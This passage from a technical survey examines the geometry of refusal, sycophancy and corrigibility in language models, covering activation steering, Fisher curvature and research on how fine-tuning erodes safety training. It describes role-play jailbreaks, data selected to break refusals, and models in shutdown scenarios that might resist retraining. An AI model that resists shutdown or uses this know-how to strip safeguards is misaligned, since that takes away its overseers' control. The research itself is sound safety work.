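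The two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, but Buchan's steering direction overlapped equally with both. This is consistent with Vennemeyer and colleagues' findings, because Buchan derived his direction from agreement in general. He also steered at layer 8, and in the early layers of Vennemeyer's models the two kinds of agreement were not yet separate. The different subspaces could partly reflect subject matter, because most of the topics he used for sycophancy were matters of taste, such as cats and dogs.

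Training can also change sycophancy without reorganising the activations. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), the sycophancy of models trained only with rewards changed gradually, while their activation geometry kept an overlap of about 0.94 to 0.95 with the original.

### The assistant axis and corrigibility

Deference may also depend on the character a model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variation between the roles' activations. The largest component separated fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, from roles such as reviewer and consultant. The team defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean across the other roles.

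They used the axis to set a floor on how assistant-like the activations could be. With v as the axis scaled to length one and τ as the floor, activation capping changes an activation h to

h + v·max(τ − h·v, 0).

Activations above the floor stay the same. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, capping reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The team had to cap 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

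The axis is only a partial guide to safety. A model's position on it correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also reports that floors set using English text fail to transfer to other languages.

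None of these tests measured whether a model accepts correction, and work on corrigibility directions is scarce. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) studies simulated scenarios in which a small model chooses between STOP, which accepts a shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves a process running. Its method combines a classifier with a direction computed from gradients, and steers with the smallest tested strength that meets preset conditions. Accepting a shutdown in such a scenario is only one part of corrigibility, because a model that chooses STOP might still resist retraining or might stop for anyone who asks.

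### Why honesty may be less concentrated

Refusal is close to a yes-or-no choice, and the first few words usually reveal it. Making "I can't" more likely is the right change for almost every harmful prompt, but the honest answer depends on the claim.

The earlier 2-by-2 example can illustrate the difference. Let the layer's two scores now stand for "yes" and "no", and let the inputs be (2, 1) for a true claim and (2, −1) for a false one. The honest answers are "yes" to the true claim and "no" to the false one. If p is the probability of the honest answer in both cases, the gradients are

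G₁ = (1 − p)[2, 1; −2, −1] and G₂ = (1 − p)[−2, 1; 2, −1].

The nonzero eigenvalues are 8(1 − p)² and 2(1 − p)², exactly as they were for refusal, but the directions have different effects on the behaviour:

| Weights that change | Share of curvature | Effect on two refusals | Effect on two honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those for the first input | 80% | Both become more likely | One becomes more likely, the other less |
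| Those for the second input | 20% | One becomes more likely, the other less | Both become more likely |

Moving the model along the stiffest direction for honesty makes it answer "yes" more often, whatever the claim. A researcher who saw only the eigenvalues could mistake this tendency to agree for honesty.

Questions with free-form answers could spread the curvature further. The honest answer to one may be "Paris" and to another "seven", and this variety could raise the rank of the gradients, as varied openings did for refusals. But a shared truth direction in earlier layers could make the gradients more similar, so it is still unclear whether honesty is less concentrated than refusal in weight space.

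### The missing curvature measurement

The closest measurement for deference concerns activation space. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, computed the Hessian of a behavioural loss with respect to a steering vector. For refusal, the loss depended on the probability of opening with "I". For sycophancy, it depended on words such as "Actually", which begin a correction. They report the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures they estimated. Two models have results for both behaviours at the same layers:

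| Model and layer | Sycophancy | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 181 | 673 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 16 | 250 | 182 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 | 765 | 1,990 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 3,727 | 647 |

Curvature was more uneven for refusal than for sycophancy at layer 10, but less uneven at layer 16. The ratio doesn't show how many directions are stiff or how large the curvature is. Focusing on the opening word also makes disagreement look as much like refusal as possible.

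Adding a vector at every token has the same effect as adding a bias to the layer, so this Hessian covers about 4,000 possible parameters. Fine-tuning changes billions of others, and their curvature also depends on the layers' inputs.

No one seems to have published a measurement of curvature in weight space for honesty, sycophancy or corrigibility. Jung and colleagues computed a Fisher matrix for avoiding social bias and common falsehoods, but their matrix combines accuracy with fairness. Nadaf measured curvature along directions shared by models trained on harmful advice, which is also a different behaviour.

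A measurement for honesty would start with questions that a model answers correctly and consistently when asked neutrally. Researchers would then add some pressure to lie, such as a user's false claim, and compute the margin

m = log P(honest answer) − log P(lie),

counting different wordings of the same answer together. The average outer product of the gradient of m with itself would show which weight changes affect the choice most. In a two-way choice, this matrix wouldn't shrink just because the model became more confident, as the Fisher matrix does. Repeating the calculation without the pressure would show how much of the sensitivity belongs to accuracy. The questions should have equal numbers of honest "yes" and "no" answers, to expose directions that only change how often the model agrees.

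For sycophancy, the test would also need users who are right, with genuine agreement as a control. For corrigibility, it should compare instructions from the people responsible for the model with the same instructions from someone without authority. Researchers could then move the weights equal distances along the leading directions for each behaviour and for refusal, and count how often each behaviour fails.

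## What sensitivity implies for steering

Adding a single vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour, and researchers often take this as evidence that the behaviour has a stiff direction. The strength of that evidence depends on the vector's length, how much other vectors of the same length would have changed the behaviour, and what else changed in the model's answers.

### From a vector to a change in behaviour

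To steer a model, researchers choose a layer, often near the middle of the network, and a vector v, usually the difference between the layer's mean activations on texts that show the behaviour and on texts that don't. While the model runs, they replace the layer's activations h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. The later layers turn the shifted activations into logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each next token. The researchers then compare the steered answers with unsteered ones.

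The Fisher matrix has a counterpart here. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations, so that a small push changes the logits by about αJv. If q is the list of next-token probabilities, the output distribution changes by

D ≈ ½α² vᵀJᵀF_out J v, with F_out = diag(q) − qqᵀ.

This is the earlier quadratic rule with G = JᵀF_out J in place of F. The part after ½α² is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A push that raises every logit equally therefore has no effect.

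In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved a version of this rule for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Steering with strength α raises the loss on those data by ½α² times the average variance, so even a small push in any direction makes the predictions slightly worse. In eleven language models, the loss on ordinary text also followed a U-shape around α = 0.

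G covers every change in the output, including changes of wording. To isolate refusal, we can return to the model that either refuses, with probability p, or complies. If g is the gradient of the refusal margin w with respect to the activations for a given prompt, then G becomes p(1 − p)ggᵀ, and g is the only stiff direction for that prompt.

### Separating prompts versus changing the output

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂. Harmless prompts average (−3, −0.5) and harmful ones (3, 0.5), and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Let the refusal margin be w = 0.2h₁ + 2h₂. The margin is −1.6 at the harmless average, where the model refuses 17% of the time, and 1.6 at the harmful average, where it refuses 83% of the time.

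| Direction | Gap between groups, in standard deviations | Fisher curvature | Push that takes the harmless average to w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (0.99, 0.16) | 6.1 | 0.039 | 3.0 |
| Most sensitive, (0.10, 1.00) | 1.6 | 0.56 | 0.8 |

The difference of means separates the groups best, but the curvature along it is only about a fifteenth of that along the most sensitive direction. Steering with it would still look successful, because adding the whole difference (length 6.1) moves the harmless average exactly to the harmful one, where the model mostly refuses. This works in any layer where the model treats the two averages differently, however gradually the margin changes between them.

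Real models also have directions that separate texts well but steer poorly. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested control at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the coarse goal was to sound enthusiastic, the middle one to use celebratory emphasis, and the fine one to include the word "hooray". They scored answers from 0 to 4 for how well they met the goal, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. These are the combined scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and language style:

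| Method | Coarse | Middle | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Written instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

At the finest level, the difference of means did no better than no steering, even though it came from pairs of answers written to differ in little but the target behaviour. The trained vector did much better, so a more effective direction existed, but in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B it scored only about 1.0 at this level. Refusal is a coarse behaviour, so success in steering it may not carry over to more exact control.

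### What a stiff direction predicts

If a behaviour has a stiff direction, a short push along it should be enough to change the behaviour. A push of strength α along v changes the margin by αg·v, so the strength needed for a given change is inversely proportional to g·v. The probability of the behaviour should also change quickly as α increases. In the two-way model, the probability of refusing rises from 10% to 90% as α increases by 4.4/(g·v). This increase is 8.4 for the difference of means in the example and 2.2 for the most sensitive direction. A push should also disturb any other behaviour whose gradient has a component along v.

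Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, estimated G itself and found it highly concentrated. If the output were equally sensitive to every activation direction, G's effective rank would be 4,096 in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The median they report is between 3 and 6, depending on the layer. In the much smaller GPT-2, it is between 18 and 131 out of a possible 768.

Their choice of text favours a low count of stiff directions. They kept only positions where the three most likely next tokens were all verb forms from their lists and together held at least 70% of the probability. When a few tokens hold most of the probability, F_out has only a few large eigenvalues. For the larger models, their approximation also kept only 50 directions. Each estimate covers a single position in a text, so the stiff directions could differ from one prompt to the next.

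### Short pushes and random pushes

Random vectors are the usual control for steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering for one behaviour affected 66 others in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. A typical significant side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. In a small control experiment, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Replacing one of the plane's two directions with a random one made the method less effective at steering refusal in most models.

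These controls support the claim that few directions matter, but they are weak evidence of how sensitive the behaviour is. In 4,096 dimensions, a random push typically has 1/64 of its length along any direction chosen in advance. A vector aligned with g will therefore move the margin about 64 times as far as a random one of the same length, whether the margin changes quickly or slowly along g.

A short push is also hard to define. Ong and colleagues looked for the strongest push that left each model's text intact, in units that correct for differences between layers. The limit was between 0.008 and 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, so a push that is modest for Qwen could ruin Gemma's answers.

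### The shape of the response

Ong and colleagues found that scores changed almost linearly with steering strength within this usable range. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line typically explained only six to eight percentage points more of the variation. This is evidence against a sharp threshold for most of these behaviours, although the middle of an S-curve also looks straight.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found S-curves over a wider range of strengths, as their theory predicts. They also proved that when α becomes very large, the output depends only on v. This is because language models rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so a large enough multiple of v outweighs the original activations. At a strength of 200, steering towards joy made tokens such as "happiness" and "laughter" the most likely, whatever the prompt. The concept's presence in such an output shows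 only what the vector stands for.

Answers get worse well before that point. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as steering strength increased, expression of a character trait rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniform steering for honesty also made a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model less coherent at high strengths.

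Testing at one steering strength doesn't show whether a model is more sensitive or has a larger maximum effect. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered the same models in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools. In all five cases he could score, the effect was larger for the agent at some strengths and smaller at others. He therefore recommends measuring the effect across the full range of strengths and comparing the strengths that give half the full effect.

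Even the half-way point depends on the model's starting margin as well as its sensitivity. In the two-way model it is −w₀/(g·v), where w₀ is the margin without steering, so a model that was already close to refusing reaches it with less steering. The width of the rise, 4.4/(g·v), doesn't depend on w₀.

### When the same vector works on some prompts only

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why this happens in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the model's behaviour and attitudes. For each set, he averaged the difference in activations between the two answers over 250 questions to get the steering vector, then measured how it shifted the balance between the two answers on 500 new questions. Steering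 was more reliable when the differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

Vector length may explain some of this. If every difference has length one and each pair has a cosine similarity of c, their average has a length of about √c. A similarity of 0.64 gives an average of length 0.8, while 0.04 gives one of length 0.2. Braun added the average itself, usually with a strength of one, so the added vector would also have been shorter for behaviours with inconsistent differences.

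For small pushes, a steering vector can raise the margin on one prompt and lower it on another only if the gradient g points in different directions for the two prompts. A difference in the gradient's length isn't enough, because the change in the margin is αg·v, and the length of g doesn't affect the sign of that change. A different vector may still raise both margins. For example, if the gradients are (2, 1) and (2, −1), a push along (0, 1) raises one margin and lowers the other, while a push along (1, 0) raises both.

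### Side effects

Ong and colleagues found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for taking the initiative by 1.09 points.

The effects followed a few patterns. One, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation. The participation ratio was between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling the results. This fits the prediction that behaviours share directions. Refusal shows a similar coupling, since every direction that Joad and colleagues added raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

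The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in their side effects. To see why, suppose behaviour A has steering vector (1, 0) and gradient (1, −1), and behaviour B has steering vector (0, 1) and gradient (1, 1). Each vector increases its own behaviour by 1. But steering for A also increases B by 1, while steering for B reduces A by 1, even though the two vectors are perpendicular. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs, as they do here.

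The evidence is mixed on whether a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts its effect on refusal. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity didn't predict this effect in Gemma-3-4B, with correlations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24 in three analyses. These correlations came from only 26 steered behaviours, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that overlap with the refusal direction does predict distorted refusals of benign prompts.

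Ong and colleagues got better predictions by taking the later layers into account. They used ordinary text to fit a linear map from the steered layer to a later one, and applied it to each steering vector. They then used probes to predict which behaviours would increase or decrease. For the largest predicted effects, they got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The affected behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, while the steered behaviour explained only 5% to 15%, so some behaviours seem to be easy to change with many different steering vectors.

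### Choosing the push by geometry

If the aim is to change one feature and leave the rest of the output alone, the best push tends to avoid stiff directions. Let b be the gradient of the feature's score. Among all pushes δ that raise the score by ρ, the one with the smallest ½δᵀGδ is

δ = ρG⁻¹b / (bᵀG⁻¹b).

Suppose G has curvature 100 along the first activation and 1 along the second, and b = (1, 1). A push along b that raises the score by 0.1 is (0.05, 0.05), and it changes the output distribution by 0.126. The push that raises the score equally with the least change to the distribution is (0.001, 0.099), which changes it by only 0.005. This push is 40% longer but lies almost entirely along the second activation, the sloppy direction. Successful steering can therefore come from a long push along a direction to which the output is barely sensitive.

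Wang, Zhao and colleagues based their method on this formula and tested it on verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs". They compared methods at equal success by measuring how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. In the early and middle layers of the larger models, the same procedure without G typically changed these probabilities 1.8 times as much as the full method in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B. Steering with the difference of means changed them 2.2 and 1.8 times as much, respectively. The full method's advantage mostly disappeared about three quarters of the way through these models. Verb forms are also much simpler than honesty or refusal, where a single token rarely shows whether steering has worked.

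*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) penalises movement along directions that are prominent in the model's ordinary activations, instead of using G. In Qwen2.5-14B, more of this movement was associated with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks tested, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

Steering can also follow a curved path. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day of the week and fitted a smooth loop through the averages. Steering along the loop from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer, whereas a straight path made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. Over weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curved paths were on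 average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along straight paths. The method requires knowing the intermediate steps, and it isn't obvious what they would be between complying and refusing.

### When steering is evidence for a stiff direction

The best evidence of a stiff direction would be a push that changes the behaviour even though it is short compared with the distance between the two groups' mean activations, or with the normal variation in activations along the vector. It should also change the behaviour more than equally long pushes along directions that matter for other behaviours, because random directions are too weak a comparison. Testing several strengths would show the range over which the behaviour increases, and the answers should remain fluent and still depend on the prompt. If the behaviour changes only when researchers add the full difference between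 the means or more, this shows that the layer distinguishes the two groups and that later layers use the distinction, but the behaviour may have changed only because the push was large.

A short push in activation space can correspond to a short or a long move in weight space, depending on the size of the inputs to the weights. Suppose the steering direction v has length one, and a weight matrix that writes to the steered layer receives inputs with mean m. Adding αvmᵀ/|m|² to the matrix produces the push αv on average, and this change has length α/|m|. A push of 0.8 therefore needs a weight change of 0.04 if |m| is 20, but 0.4 if |m| is 2.

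## Why ordinary fine-tuning can drift into sensitive directions

A random change to billions of weights almost entirely misses any small set of directions. If refusal depended on only a few directions, we might expect fine-tuning on harmless text to leave it alone, but often it doesn't. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models for a single pass over ordinary datasets. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and counted the answers that got the worst possible rating for harm:

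| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Instructions about images | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama-2 experiments used the officially recommended learning rate and batch size. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Extra passes over the data didn't necessarily weaken it further, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Safeguards against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than others. Different kinds of refusal may depend on different directions, or the models may have refused requests on some subjects less reliably before fine-tuning.

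Fine-tuning, however, follows a gradient, which might point partly along the sensitive directions from the start. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues studied the less obvious possibility that training starts perpendicular to these directions and then turns towards them.

### Three conditions for drift

Let θ* be the weights of the safety-trained model, F its safety Fisher matrix, and P the projection onto the d leading eigenvectors of F. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and H the Hessian of that loss. The product Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along g. Springer and colleagues combine three conditions into what they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

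| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank sensitivity | λ_d ≥ λ, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to at most ε | Safety is sensitive to d directions and barely to the rest |
| Initial orthogonality | ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε | Fine-tuning starts out almost perpendicular to those directions |
| Curvature coupling | ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ | The path bends into those directions as training proceeds |

The factor F^½ multiplies each component by the square root of its curvature, so movement along stiffer directions counts for more.

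### From a curved path to a fourth power

The proof replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for very small steps, in which dθ/dt = −g(θ). Time t corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Differentiating again gives d²θ/dt² = −H(dθ/dt) = Hg, so near the start

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

Within the sensitive subspace, initial orthogonality keeps the first term small, and curvature coupling makes the second at least γt²/2 after weighting by F^½. Springer and colleagues therefore obtain

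‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ γt²/2 − εt − terms of order t³.

By the quadratic rule, the safety loss is at least half the square of this. It is about γ²t⁴/8 once εt is small by comparison, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. If the gradient had a clear component along the sensitive directions from the start, the weights would move along them in proportion to t and the loss would grow as t², so doubling the time would multiply it by four.

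A model with two weights, x and y, shows how the path bends. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x + xy, and start at x = y = 0. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only x. But the gradient's second component equals x, so y starts to change as x grows. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. If the safety loss has curvature 4 along y and none along x, then γ = 2 and the safety loss is about ½ × 4 × (t²/2)² = t⁴/2.

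Now suppose that γ = 2 and ε = 0.01. Leaving out the terms of order t³, the bound gives:

| t | γt²/2 | εt | Weighted movement, at least | Safety loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.0007 |

The loss grows about 18-fold here rather than 16-fold because εt matters less over time. Before t = 0.01, the bound on the movement is negative and therefore uninformative.

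### Problems with the proof

Springer and colleagues state that the loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, but the factor λ counts the curvature a second time, because the definition of γ already includes F^½. In the two-weight example, λ is 4 and the loss is t⁴/2, while λγ²t⁴/8 would give 2t⁴, four times the actual loss. The proof in their appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without λ.

The appendix also has a larger error term than the main text because it multiplies εt by the square root of F's largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue were 100, the guaranteed loss would be zero at t = 0.1 and 0.0002 at t = 0.2.

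A more serious problem is that the quadratic rule leaves out terms of order ‖θ − θ*‖³. The weights move a distance roughly proportional to t, so those terms can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The proof doesn't show that they are small enough to ignore.

We can see why this matters if we keep the same fine-tuning loss but change the refusal margin to w = 4 + k(y + x²/2). At the start, w changes with y but not with x, so all three conditions still hold for a suitable k. Fine-tuning again moves y to about −t²/2, but it also moves x to about t, which adds about t²/2 to the sum and nearly cancels the effect of y. At t = 0.1, y + x²/2 is 0.0000125, so the model refuses almost as it did before. If x²/2 were subtracted instead, the two effects would add up, and the loss would be about four times what γ predicts.

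The three conditions therefore don't guarantee that the loss grows as t⁴. It still typically grows that fast if fine-tuning has no first-order effect on refusal, because the log-probabilities then change in proportion to t² and the KL divergence grows with the square of that change. But the size of the loss also depends on how refusal curves along the path, which γ doesn't include.

The proof also assumes that the safety-trained model already gives the ideal distribution of answers, so any change counts as damage, even one that makes the model refuse more harmful requests. Real models can still improve. Guo and colleagues, for example, used extra safety training to remove Llama-3.1's remaining unsafe answers. The appendix uses a weaker assumption, but it still implies that, to first order, no small change could make the model safer.

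The result holds only for a short time, and Springer and colleagues don't estimate how short. It also describes smooth gradient flow, whereas developers usually train with small random batches and optimisers such as Adam. The sensitive subspace can rotate as the weights move, and the appendix shows that this rotation can subtract a term of order t² from the bound on the movement. That term can be as large as the drift, so the result holds only if the coupling is strong enough.

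The coupling is an assumption. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable, but they prove it only for models and tasks where γ is large enough, and they never measure γ. Four of the same researchers later restated the theory more modestly (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026). They call the three properties sufficient for degradation and say that protecting a fixed set of directions "can fail". The cancelling example shows that the conditions as first published are not sufficient without a further assumption.

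Measuring γ should be feasible, although Springer and colleagues call the second-order calculation computationally prohibitive. The measurement requires only the product Hg, not the whole Hessian, and Hg takes two extra gradient computations. Researchers could then compare the component of Hg in the sensitive subspace with that of a random vector of the same length.

### What the experiments show

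Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. A language model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful):

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
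| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca instructions | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The selected Alpaca instructions look harmless, but earlier researchers picked them because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Llama with LoRA scored 1.10 for harmfulness after training on summaries or maths problems, compared with 1.11 before, which contradicts Springer and colleagues' conclusion that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

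The Fisher spectra fell steeply in every type of weight matrix, as the low-rank condition requires, although this estimate too came from only 100 examples. To test whether fine-tuning moved the weights along the sensitive directions, the team computed an overlap score for each matrix. If ΔW is the total change to the matrix and R is a random projection that compresses it to 4,096 numbers, the score is

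OS = (R vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (R vec(ΔW)),

where vec lists the entries of the matrix as one vector and F is the Fisher matrix in the compressed coordinates. This is twice the loss that the quadratic rule predicts.

Under full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets scored about as high as the openly harmful data, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower. The selected Alpaca instructions raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but their scores didn't clearly differ from those of the ordinary datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the projection, or the variety of Alpaca's subjects, may explain this.

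This exception matters because the theory is meant to explain how harmless-looking data can break refusal. The datasets the score did pick out contain bad advice or openly harmful answers. Qwen's high harmfulness after training on ordinary maths problems is also hard to reconcile with a low overlap.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix measured before training less relevant.

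The overlap score depends on both the direction and the distance that the weights move. A dataset that moves them twice as far in the same direction gets four times the score, so dividing by ‖ΔW‖² would make the comparison more informative. Computing the score also requires the fine-tuned weights, so a developer could use it as a warning before deployment but not before training.

The score measures only where the weights ended up, so a high score could mean that the first gradient pointed along the sensitive directions or that the path bent towards them later. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix tracks the safety loss during training, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

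Springer and colleagues argue that safety failures that look sudden reflect this smooth, accelerating growth. But pass-or-fail scoring can also make a steady decline in safety look sudden, so a sudden-looking failure alone is weak evidence of fourth-power growth.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* measured the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat during deliberate training on harmful answers. The ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and 76.4% after four. The increase after four steps was 3.6 times the increase after two, which is closer to the factor of four expected if the gradient points along sensitive directions from the start than to the factor of 16 expected if it doesn't. A gradient along sensitive directions from the start makes sense for harmful data. The comparison is rough because the ASR can't exceed 100% and doesn't measure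 KL divergence.

### Rival explanations

Several other explanations could account for the same loss of safety, and each suggests a different way to prevent it:

| Explanation | Source of the damage | What should protect refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature drift | The training path bends into sensitive directions | Tracking those directions as they change |
| Conflicting gradients | Some examples push directly against safety | Removing those examples |
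| Similar data | The new data resemble the safety training data | Choosing less similar data |
| Optimiser settings | Training steps are too large or too noisy | Gentler training on the same data |
| First words | Training changes how answers begin | Keeping the openings close to the original |

These explanations don't exclude one another. Conflicting gradients, for instance, are the case in which the first gradient already points along the sensitive directions.

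Guo and colleagues found that removing conflicting examples reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Curvature drift could explain the remaining damage, but so could conflict in the examples they kept. Even the examples ranked least conflicting can have gradients that aren't perpendicular to the sensitive directions.

#### The content of the data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, focus on the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety-training data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises them as claiming that such similarity can override a model's safeguards.

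In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) report results that suggest the opposite. They measured how similar three instruction datasets were to a public safety dataset, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. ORCA was the most similar, at 0.013, and the attack success rate after training on it was at most 0.19%. Alpaca scored 0.005 and Dolly 0.002, and their attack success rates were 18.46% and 15.96%.

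Kim and colleagues doubt that similarity alone explains the difference, because all three similarities are so close to zero. The public dataset may also differ from the data that Meta used to train Llama-2's safeguards. Another possible reason for ORCA's safety is that its answers imitate GPT-4's explanations, which may include some refusals or cautious wording.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) proposes that harmless data can teach a model to comply with requests it would have refused. The researchers took harmless instructions, rewrote them so that a safety-trained model tended to refuse, and paired them with the original helpful answers. Training on these pairs made three models more likely to answer harmful requests. The effect occurred only when the gap between the model's refusal and the given answer was large enough and the data had no narrow surface cue that the model could learn instead.

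This account may apply to the models that Guo and colleagues had trained on 10,000 refusals, if that training also made them refuse harmless requests. It is less convincing for the original Llama-3.1, which presumably already answered most Alpaca instructions but still lost its refusals.

#### Optimiser settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update, training for longer when gentler settings slowed learning. These are the ASRs on AdvBench after training on Dolly:

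| Model | Ordinary settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.96% | 4.62% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.46% | 13.27% |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.04% | 18.27% |

The improvement is large, but two of the models still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the prompts. With the best settings, all three models also scored five to nine points lower on a set of harmless prompts. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from a general reluctance to answer.

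Averaging the weights during training reduced Llama-2's ASR further, to 2.70%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the average retaining the original model's weights, but their formula doesn't obviously retain them. In the version that worked best, each new average is 25% of the previous average and 75% of the current weights. After ten steps, the original weights make up about a millionth of the average. If each step instead starts from the average, the method amounts to making every step 25% smaller. Neither effect seems enough to explain such a large improvement.

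Training settings can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on ORCA did almost no harm to safety where fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly did. *DataRx* (2026) adds that Mistral, which had the weakest safeguards of the models tested, lost much of its safety even at a low learning rate. Lower rates also generally gave worse accuracy on the new task.

Gentler settings might work by keeping the weights closer to where they started. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights moved further tended to have higher attack success rates. But distance is an unreliable guide when the direction also changes. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that fine-tuning runs that move the weights equally far can have very different effects on general abilities. It also finds that many methods for stabilising training mostly change how fast a model degrades along the same path.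 If the same holds for safety, a lower learning rate may in some cases only delay the damage.

#### The first words of an answer

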